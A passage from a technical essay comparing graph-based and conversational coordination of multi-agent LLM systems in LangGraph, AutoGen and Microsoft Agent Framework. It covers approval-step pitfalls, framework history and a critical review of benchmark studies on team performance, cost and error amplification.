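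LangChain's approval example for LangGraph has a similar weakness. The program asks a person whether to transfer $500 and proceeds if Python treats the answer as true. LangChain tells developers to pass the answer as `True` or `False`. If a program passed the typed word "no" instead, the run would proceed, because Python treats any non-empty text as true. Newer versions of LangGraph can check the answer against a declared schema with an `approved` field and reject answers that don't match.

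### What a graph guarantees

A graph limits a run to the routes in its code. In the spreadsheet example, the only route to "send" is through "confirm", so no wording from a model can make the program skip the approval. But the graph doesn't control what happens inside a node. If the code that "run" executes has access to an email account, a model could write code that emails the customer directly, so the developer still has to restrict what each node can do.

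The routes in the code may also differ from what the developer intended. A LangGraph node can select the next node to run, but any fixed edges from that node still apply. Suppose "confirm" has a fixed edge to "send" and also selects a "cancel" node when the person refuses. If the person refuses, LangGraph would run both nodes and send the email anyway. LangChain warns developers not to mix the two routing methods.

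Checkpoints let a run resume after a pause, even if the developer has changed the graph in the meantime. The developer can safely add nodes while a run is waiting. But if the developer renames or removes the node that the run is about to enter, the run fails when it resumes. Renaming a value in the state loses what was saved under the old name.

Graphs are also easier to test. Liberty's *Nodes & Edges in Microsoft Agent Framework* recommends testing executors separately and keeping models as processing steps that don't control the flow. For example, a developer could replace the reviewer with a function that always returns `approved` as false, and check that the editor never runs. This test needs no model calls and gives the same result every time. A group chat with a fixed speaking order allows similar tests, but if a model picks the speakers, the developer has to replace that model too.

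A graph cannot guarantee that the text inside a node is correct. The reviewer may miss a false statement, and the editor may add one. A single node can also involve many tool calls, because an agent in Agent Framework keeps calling tools by default until it has a final answer. The graph treats this whole run as one step.

### Steps that nobody foresaw

If the spreadsheet again mixes dollars and euros, the graph has no node for asking the user which currency to use. The "write" node can only produce code, so the model may convert everything to one currency or ignore the difference. The person at "confirm" might notice, but the number in the email would look plausible. A developer can add a node for such questions, but only after someone discovers that the program needs one.

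LangGraph can handle an unexpected amount of work more easily than an unexpected kind of work. If a file turns out to have 30 sheets, the program can run the same node once for each sheet, in parallel. But the developer must already have written a node that can process a sheet.

Graphs can also become unwieldy. A graph with *n* nodes can have up to *n*(*n* − 1) edges between different nodes, which is 6 for three nodes and 90 for ten. If any of ten specialists might need any other, the developer can include all 90 edges, but the graph then places almost no limits on which specialist can follow which. With fewer edges, a specialist may not be able to reach another that it needs.

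When parallel branches lead to the same node, the developer has to decide whether the node waits for all of them or starts with the first. In GraphFlow this is a setting on the edges. Workflow has a type of edge that collects messages from several executors for one recipient, but the developer can also write the rule into the receiving executor. One of Microsoft's examples does the latter and seems to implement the "first" rule incorrectly. The executor labels a message "First" and outputs it, but nothing stops it from doing the same with the second message.

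When the developer abhinav-aegis (2025) proposed GraphFlow, one user commented that ready-made workflows were easier to understand than nodes, edges and conditions. The developer agreed and suggested offering common patterns, such as sequences and loops, on top of the graph.

Defenders of conversation can reply that anyone who designs a graph has to guess how the work will go. Microsoft makes a version of this argument in its July 2026 post on Agent Framework's orchestration patterns, saying that many developers of multi-agent programs end up writing their own code to choose the next agent, detect stalls and decide when the work is finished. It suggests letting Magentic, its version of Magentic-One, do this on "a task you would not trust to a hand-wired pipeline". Microsoft's guide to GraphFlow similarly advises developers to start with a simple team, and to use a graph when they need strict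 control over the order in which agents act or when different outcomes should lead to different next steps.

This reply is convincing when nobody can list the steps in advance, as with an open-ended research question. It is weaker when a program makes payments or deletes files, because those steps need a check that runs regardless of the model's output. A manager that plans the work can also make mistakes, as the original Magentic-One did in judging whether its team was stuck or had finished. The post gives no figures that compare the two approaches.

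### Combined designs

Developers can combine designs in one program. Agent Framework's group chat, for example, is a star-shaped graph with an orchestrator in the middle. Ten agents need only 20 edges, one in each direction between each agent and the orchestrator. The orchestrator does the manager's job, so the agents have the same freedom as in an ordinary group chat.

A group chat can also be a single node in a larger graph. For example, fixed steps could collect the data for a report, a writer and a critic could discuss the draft for as long as necessary, and a person could then approve the result. Agent Framework supports this because its group chat builder returns an ordinary workflow, which the developer can place inside another. But the group chat outputs its full list of messages, so the developer may need to add a step that extracts the final draft.

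In the reverse arrangement, an agent in a conversation runs a whole graph through a single tool call. A support agent could talk freely with a customer and call a refund tool that checks the order, asks an employee for approval and then makes the payment. The agent decides whether to call the tool, but it can't skip the order check or the approval. If the employee takes a day to answer, the tool has to return something like "waiting for approval" so that the conversation can continue.

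An agent can also serve as a tool for another agent. In Microsoft's example, a coordinator calls a writer as if it were a function and gets the text back. The coordinator keeps control of the conversation, whereas in a handoff the writer would take over. Wu and colleagues' maths assistant consulted a human expert in much the same way in 2023. In AutoGen, the developer has to stop the coordinator from making several tool calls at once, because simultaneous calls to the same agent could interfere with each other. Agent Framework doesn't need this precaution because its agents keep no history between calls by default.

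These combinations let developers use conversation only for the parts of a task that need it. The research assistant Denario, for example, uses AG2 for data analysis and LangGraph for writing papers.

### From AutoGen to Agent Framework

Some of AutoGen's original creators, including Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, began developing AG2 as a separate project in November 2024, two months before Microsoft released its rewritten AutoGen. They continued from version 0.2, so AG2 kept the conversational design of 2023 while Microsoft moved towards graphs.

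On 1 October 2025, Microsoft released a preview of Agent Framework, which merged AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for connecting language models to company systems. Microsoft (2025) said developers wanted both AutoGen's new ways of coordinating agents and Semantic Kernel's stability. In a comparison table, Microsoft rates AutoGen's readiness for large companies as "Minimal" and says the new framework offers monitoring, approvals and long runs that can recover from interruptions.

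In Microsoft's *AutoGen Update*, maintainer Eric Zhu called the graph-based workflow the most significant change for AutoGen users. Patterns such as Magentic now run on top of it.

These reasons mostly concern running and supervising programs, which is easier when the steps are explicit. They don't show that graphs produce better results than conversations. Microsoft also had two overlapping products to maintain, and VentureBeat saw the merger as part of a strategy to combine building, monitoring and data protection in one place.

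AutoGen's last release with new features came out on 30 September 2025, according to the software company Atlan. Microsoft told VentureBeat that AutoGen would still receive bug fixes and security patches. The community has since taken over maintenance, so users may have to rely on volunteers for such fixes.

When Agent Framework reached version 1.0 in April 2026, Microsoft listed sequential, concurrent, handoff, group chat and Magentic-One orchestration as stable, but the Python package that contains these patterns didn't reach 1.0 until July. Microsoft's migration guide still lists handoffs and model-based speaker selection as future features, although the current release supports both.

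| AutoGen | Closest equivalent in Agent Framework |
|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | Group chat with a function that rotates the speakers |
| Speaker selection by a model | Group chat with an agent as orchestrator |
| Swarm | Handoff |
| Magentic-One | Magentic |
| GraphFlow | Workflow |

For fixed rotation, the migration guide instead recommends the sequential pattern. But this pattern goes through the agents only once, so it doesn't suit a writer and a critic who need several rounds.

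Microsoft has continued to work on interrupted runs. It recently added better support for saving and resuming workflows, and for tracking approvals, to the Python package that connects agents to user interfaces (Taylor, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Agent Framework*).

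## Which kind of coordination does better in controlled tests?

Microsoft's move from conversations to graphs doesn't show which design produces better results. A fair test has to compare systems that differ only in how their agents coordinate, and many comparisons don't do this. Suppose a team made up of a planner, a web searcher and a writer answers questions better than a single agent. If the single agent couldn't search the web, the search might explain the whole gain, and so might a larger token budget for the team. AutoGen's early experiments had this problem, because adding an agent usually also meant adding a tool or a list of facts.

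### More agents or more information?

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, treat a team of agents as a way of getting evidence to whoever makes the final decision. Some evidence, such as the user's request, is available to every agent, and some, such as a search result, enters through a single agent. They prove that no team can do better on average than an ideal decision maker with all the same evidence, because the agents' messages add no information about the right answer beyond what the evidence already contains.

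Suppose all the agents share the same evidence, *B*, and the last one sees only a message, *M*, based on it. If *Y* is the right answer, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the last agent gave to it, relying on the message costs at least

*I*(*Y*; *B* | *M*)

on average. This is the information about the right answer that the evidence contains but the message lacks. In a chain of agents, each handover adds its own loss, and none of the losses can be negative. In the earlier database example, once the condition about Maria had dropped out, no later agent could have recovered it from the messages alone.

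A difference in scores between systems therefore can't show which design coordinates better if the systems also differ in their tools, the documents they retrieve or the amount of text that reaches the final agent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call this a "non-identifiability theorem", meaning that one can't identify the cause from the results. In their paper it is a remark that follows a theorem, and it is mostly the ordinary logic of a controlled experiment.

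The proof is about an ideal decision maker that can read any amount of evidence without missing anything. A language model can't do that, so the proof doesn't show that a real single agent will beat a team. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) changes the model only by limiting how much the central decision maker can take in. Dividing the reading among several agents can then make sense, if they lose less in handing over their results than one overloaded agent would have missed.

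Ao and colleagues also tested language models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini.

| Arrangement | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One agent | 90.7 |
| Chain of two agents | 41.2 |
| Chain of three agents | 43.5 |
| Chain of five agents | 22.5 |
| Chain of three agents that pass on probabilities | 75.2 |

The chain of five did no better than guessing, which would give 25%. The last agent in each chain presumably couldn't see the original question, since a model that answers 90.7% of the questions correctly alone would be unlikely to drop to 41% if it could still read them. The experiment shows how much a poor handover can reduce accuracy, and a team whose members all read the task would probably lose far less. The format of the handover also mattered, since passing on probabilities recovered most of the loss.

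Lookup tools helped only when they supplied information the model lacked. On the same questions, giving the single agent a Wikipedia tool lowered its score slightly, to 87.2%. On questions about a synthetic knowledge base, whose contents the model couldn't have known, a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%.

A later version of the paper adds a small test of review. A model planned eight service assignments from short reports and got five right. A reviewer that read the same reports also ended up with five correct plans. A second reviewer, which could look up the full records, got all eight right after an average of 2.25 lookups. Rereading the same evidence can still help when the first agent has used it badly, which may be why OptiGuide's separate checker improved results in 2023 without any new facts.

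### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to vary only the coordination. They later extended the study from four benchmarks to six. It covers 260 configurations, each combining a language model, a benchmark and one of five arrangements of agents. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

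| Arrangement | Who sends messages to whom | How the team reaches an answer | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | One agent works alone | 7.2 |
| Independent | Each agent reports to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the reports without comparing them | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | Every agent to every other | The agents debate in rounds until they agree | 26.1 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator and each agent | The orchestrator assigns the work, checks it and combines it | 27.7 |
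| Hybrid | As in centralised, plus some direct messages | The orchestrator decides after the agents have consulted each other | 44.3 |

All five arrangements had the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. The next table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for three kinds of team. On Finance Agent, for example, +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

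| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent (%) | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Work of a junior financial analyst | 34.9 | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across many web pages | 31.8 | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9 | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 52.2 | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
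| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The hybrid team did best of the four on PlanCraft, but still scored 39.1% below the single agent. On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, the independent team gained 1.7% and the centralised team lost 19.2%. Across all the tests, the teams averaged 0.3% worse than a single agent, but individual results included very large gains and losses.

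The records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. To analyse a merger, a single agent had to search the news, company filings and other sources in turn, without getting far into any of them. A centralised team gave regulation, filings and effects on operations to three different agents, and the orchestrator combined their findings. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and completed the craft. The centralised team had one agent research the recipe, a second check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting. Only the third agent was necessary, and the other two used up part of the budget.

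The decentralised team is the closest of these arrangements to free conversation, and the centralised team resembles Magentic-One. The decentralised team did better on three of the five benchmarks in the table and the centralised team on two, with gaps of one to five percentage points. Results depended much more on whether a task suited a team at all than on which of these two teams worked on it.

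Independent agents did worst on all five, but this was partly because the aggregator Kim and colleagues used only joined the agents' reports together. A majority vote could have removed some of the errors, at least on tasks with short answers.

### The price of coordination

Kim and colleagues report overheads of 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralised, 285% for centralised and 515% for hybrid. These figures measure extra turns, not tokens. The hybrid team took 44.3 turns, 515% more than the single agent's 7.2.

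With a fixed token budget, more turns mean shorter ones. An attempt of 4,800 tokens leaves about 667 tokens per turn for the single agent but only 108 for the hybrid team. The results therefore show how teams perform when coordination leaves them fewer tokens for reasoning. A team might do better with a larger budget, but a fair comparison would give the single agent that budget too.

It isn't entirely clear what the budget covered. The paper reports that the single agent achieved about five times as many successes per token as the hybrid team, although they succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 45.2%). This would be impossible if both had used the same number of tokens, so the budget probably left out some of the tokens agents used for messages.

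### Two measures of error

In the study, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and a centralised team 4.4 times. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every time would fail only 1.87 times as often. The amplification figures therefore can't be a comparison of how many wrong answers each system gave.

The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level figures. Kim and colleagues estimated from the tokens in each run how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination, with the single agent as 1. Decentralised teams scored 7.8 and hybrid teams 5.1. They also defined a task-level measure, which is simply

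(share of tasks the team fails) / (share of tasks the single agent fails).

They put this at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The paper's average success rates give even lower figures, from about 0.98 for decentralised teams to 1.18 for independent ones. An orchestrator that checks the work may well save a lot of wasted effort, but its effect on final answers was much smaller than the first set of figures suggests. The trace-level measure also had no significant effect of its own on success after controlling for other features of the teams.

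### Predicting which arrangement will work

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's success rate from the language model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. On data held back from the fitting, it explained about 37% of the variation in success rates (*R*² = 0.373). A simpler formula that used only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36%, so the coordination measures added very little to the prediction.

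The formula did better at ranking the arrangements. It picked the best of the five for 87% of the held-back configurations, compared with 54% for a rule based only on the model's ability and 20% for random choice. However, these configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest of the data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that success rates are hard to predict on a benchmark the formula hasn't been fitted to, and most developers with a new task are in that position.

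The paper describes its most robust result as the finding that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks, but the evidence for this is weaker than that description suggests. In the strictest statistical test, the coefficient for the single agent's score alone stays clearly significant (*p* = 0.004), but it is positive, so it shows only that tasks on which one agent does well are also easier for teams. Diminishing returns correspond to a different coefficient, which combines the single agent's score with the number of agents, and the paper treats that one as only a pattern in the expected direction in the same test.

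The threshold fits some of the data, matching about 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the two benchmarks added later. But the decentralised team improved on a single agent that already solved 62.9% of Workbench, while the centralised team did much worse than the single agent on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent solved only 34.4%. Whether the work divides into separate parts seems to be a better guide than the threshold.

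On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each configuration ran on only 20 tasks, so a single success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Across all eight models, the hybrid team's 2.1% deficit on SWE-bench Verified amounts to fewer than two of 160 runs. Every arrangement used the same prompts, which may have suited some better than others. Stronger models have since replaced those in the study. If the threshold is real, teams should be less useful with these newer models on the same tasks, but developers may also give the models harder tasks on which a single agent often fails.

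### Forecasts from the same information

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov designed their prediction-market experiment, published in May 2026, to meet the conditions that Ao and colleagues had set out. They knew of no earlier study that did so, they wrote, although Kim and colleagues had already fixed the tools, prompts and reasoning budget. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the probabilities of 100 events on the betting site Polymarket, all decided after the model's training data ended. The agents had the same tools and no web search, but total computing per question was not controlled and varied between the arrangements.

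The five arrangements were independent forecasts that the program combined, a chain in which each agent built on the previous one, a debate with mutual criticism, an orchestrator with specialists, and a group that had to reach a consensus. The researchers compared them by the Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The five averages were within 0.028 of each other.

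Comparing five arrangements means testing ten pairs, so a standard correction for multiple tests requires *p*-values below 0.005. No pair came close to that threshold. The clearest differences, with *p*-values of about 0.08, were between the consensus group, which seemed to do worst, and three of the others. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming the consensus group's disadvantage would take 500 to 700 markets, and that distinguishing most of the others would take about 1,500 to 2,500.

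The study also reports that two arrangements offered the best combinations of cost and accuracy. Independent forecasts cost little, and the chain had the best score. The debate and the orchestrator cost more without being more accurate. The differences were so small that another 100 markets could easily change this ranking.

None of the arrangements beat the market price, which the agents could see. Without web search, the agents had little to add to what traders already knew, so they could do better by repeating the price than by arguing themselves away from it. The experiment may therefore mostly measure how much each kind of discussion disturbs a good first estimate, and it is weak evidence about tasks in which agents have to find new information. The researchers are running the same five arrangements on future events with web search, which should be more informative.

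### Between central control and local choice

In most systems, either a single controller or the individual agents decide what happens next. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested mixtures of the two. In the centralised branch, a controller plans the work, chooses an agent for each step and reviews the result. In the decentralised branch, the agent with the task decides whether to do it, split it or forward it to another agent. Both branches use the same five agents and the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B.

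A setting *d* between 0 and 1 determines the mixture. At 0 the centralised branch receives the whole task, and at 1 the decentralised branch does. In between, a coordinator first divides the task into units and sends each one to the decentralised branch with probability *q*:

- for *d* up to 0.5, the units are small and *q* = 2*d*;
- for *d* above 0.5, the units are larger and *q* = 2*d* − 1.

Two neighbouring settings can behave very differently. At 0.5, every small unit goes to the decentralised branch, but at 0.51 the units are larger and only about 2% of them do. Peng and colleagues count the higher setting as giving more freedom because each agent that receives a larger unit has more to decide.

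They tried 15 settings on reasoning questions from five domains, with one domain tested in two versions. In five of the six cases, some intermediate setting had higher average accuracy than both extremes. This is weak evidence for mixing the two, because 13 of the 15 settings were intermediate. If all 15 were equally good, chance alone would put an intermediate setting on top in an average of 5.2 of the six cases. The intermediate settings also had a coordinator that divided up the task, which the extremes lacked.

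Two other findings don't depend on picking the best setting after seeing the results. No setting was best in every domain, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' results. Accuracy generally varied less between repeated runs when the units were small, and that consistency may matter more to a developer than slightly higher average accuracy.

### What a test of conversation against a graph would need

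These studies compare patterns of communication and control, but none tests AutoGen against LangGraph, or a group chat against a graph of fixed steps, with the same model, tools and task. Kim and colleagues' decentralised agents debated in rounds, so no agent or manager had to choose the next speaker. Their centralised team had an orchestrator that could revise its decisions, which a graph of fixed steps can't do.

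A fair test would change one of the three decisions at a time. AutoGen makes this convenient because its GraphFlow and group chat both broadcast every message by default. A researcher could run the same agents, with the same tools and stopping condition, once with a model choosing the next speaker and once with the graph's edges determining it. Any consistent difference in results would come from how the program decides which agent acts next. The token count would have to include the calls that select speakers. A second experiment could keep the order fixed and change only which messages each agent reads.

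Two results offer indirect evidence in favour of giving agents a procedure. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) found that models that do well alone often do worse when they have to work together without a fixed protocol. In Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing game, spelling out the best strategy helped. However, Yadav and colleagues already knew the best strategy, and a graph is also easiest to write when the developer knows what should happen.

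### Comparisons with a strong single agent

A single agent with good tools is often the strongest competitor to a multi-agent system, and several studies from 2026 include one for comparison. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested whether delegating searches to other agents helps a model answer questions, using separate sets of questions about events before and after the model's training data ended. Delegation did not consistently improve accuracy. When the delegating model lacked the necessary knowledge, delegation could make accuracy much worse, but the same model did much better when it used the search tools itself.

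The comparison is useful because the single agent had the same model and direct access to the tools. The agents working together repeatedly distorted questions they passed to one another, searched inefficiently, and lost or failed to use information. Delegation did the most harm on questions about recent events, possibly because a model that doesn't know about an event may struggle to tell another agent what to look for.

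Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models also did worse at programming together than one did alone. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, Xu and colleagues found in 2026 that single agents with the same tools and retrieved text often matched or beat multi-agent workflows at a much lower cost.

Other results are more mixed. In *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), a multi-agent method called EvoAgent had its largest gain on BBH, a set of varied reasoning problems, but fell behind on two sets of maths problems and one of programming tasks. Another workflow in the paper created an average of about six extra agents per run in the runs with detailed records. The paper acknowledges that its data can't show whether these agents helped, because no experiment turned this ability off or fixed the number of agents.

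Part of a team's benefit may come just from making several attempts. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* cites findings that a single agent working over several turns can match teams of copies of the same model, and that many automatically designed teams amount in practice to self-consistency, or voting over repeated answers. Voting works best when the attempts fail independently. With three agents that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 80% if they always make the same mistakes. Copies of one model that read the same text are likely to share many of their mistakes.

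Cost makes the comparison less favorable to multi-agent teams. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system, which used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Research tasks involve much more work than chats, so the figure doesn't show how many of the extra tokens went to coordination. But a developer willing to pay for that many tokens should also test a single agent with the same token budget.

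### Leaving out agents and messages

If some parts of a team contribute nothing, a program could learn to leave them out. *Learning What to Skip* (2026) describes a method that estimates, while a workflow is running, whether a remaining step is still necessary for the task. The main version has a planner, two agents that carry out the plan, a verifier and a summariser. The method learns from the effects of omitting individual steps, and it can keep an early step but skip a later one if the intermediate results make it unnecessary. A verifier, for example, might add little once the code has passed its tests.

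Other methods choose how the agents are arranged. Kim and colleagues cite two examples. A system by Zhang and colleagues selects a different arrangement for each question and performed about as well as its competitors at 6% to 45% of the cost. In a system by Dang and colleagues, an orchestrator improved by settling on small groups of agents that return to each other repeatedly. Along with the earlier methods that saved tokens by removing unnecessary messages, these results suggest that many hand-designed teams communicate more than they need to.

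Results from methods that cut communication between agents don't show that the remaining communication is worth the tokens it uses. A team that can do the task with 20% of the original tokens is a clear improvement on the original team, but the original team may have been a poor choice for the task. On PlanCraft, where a single agent did best, an ideal method of this kind would have removed two of the three agents. Tests of these methods therefore also need to include one agent with the same tools and the same reduced token budget.
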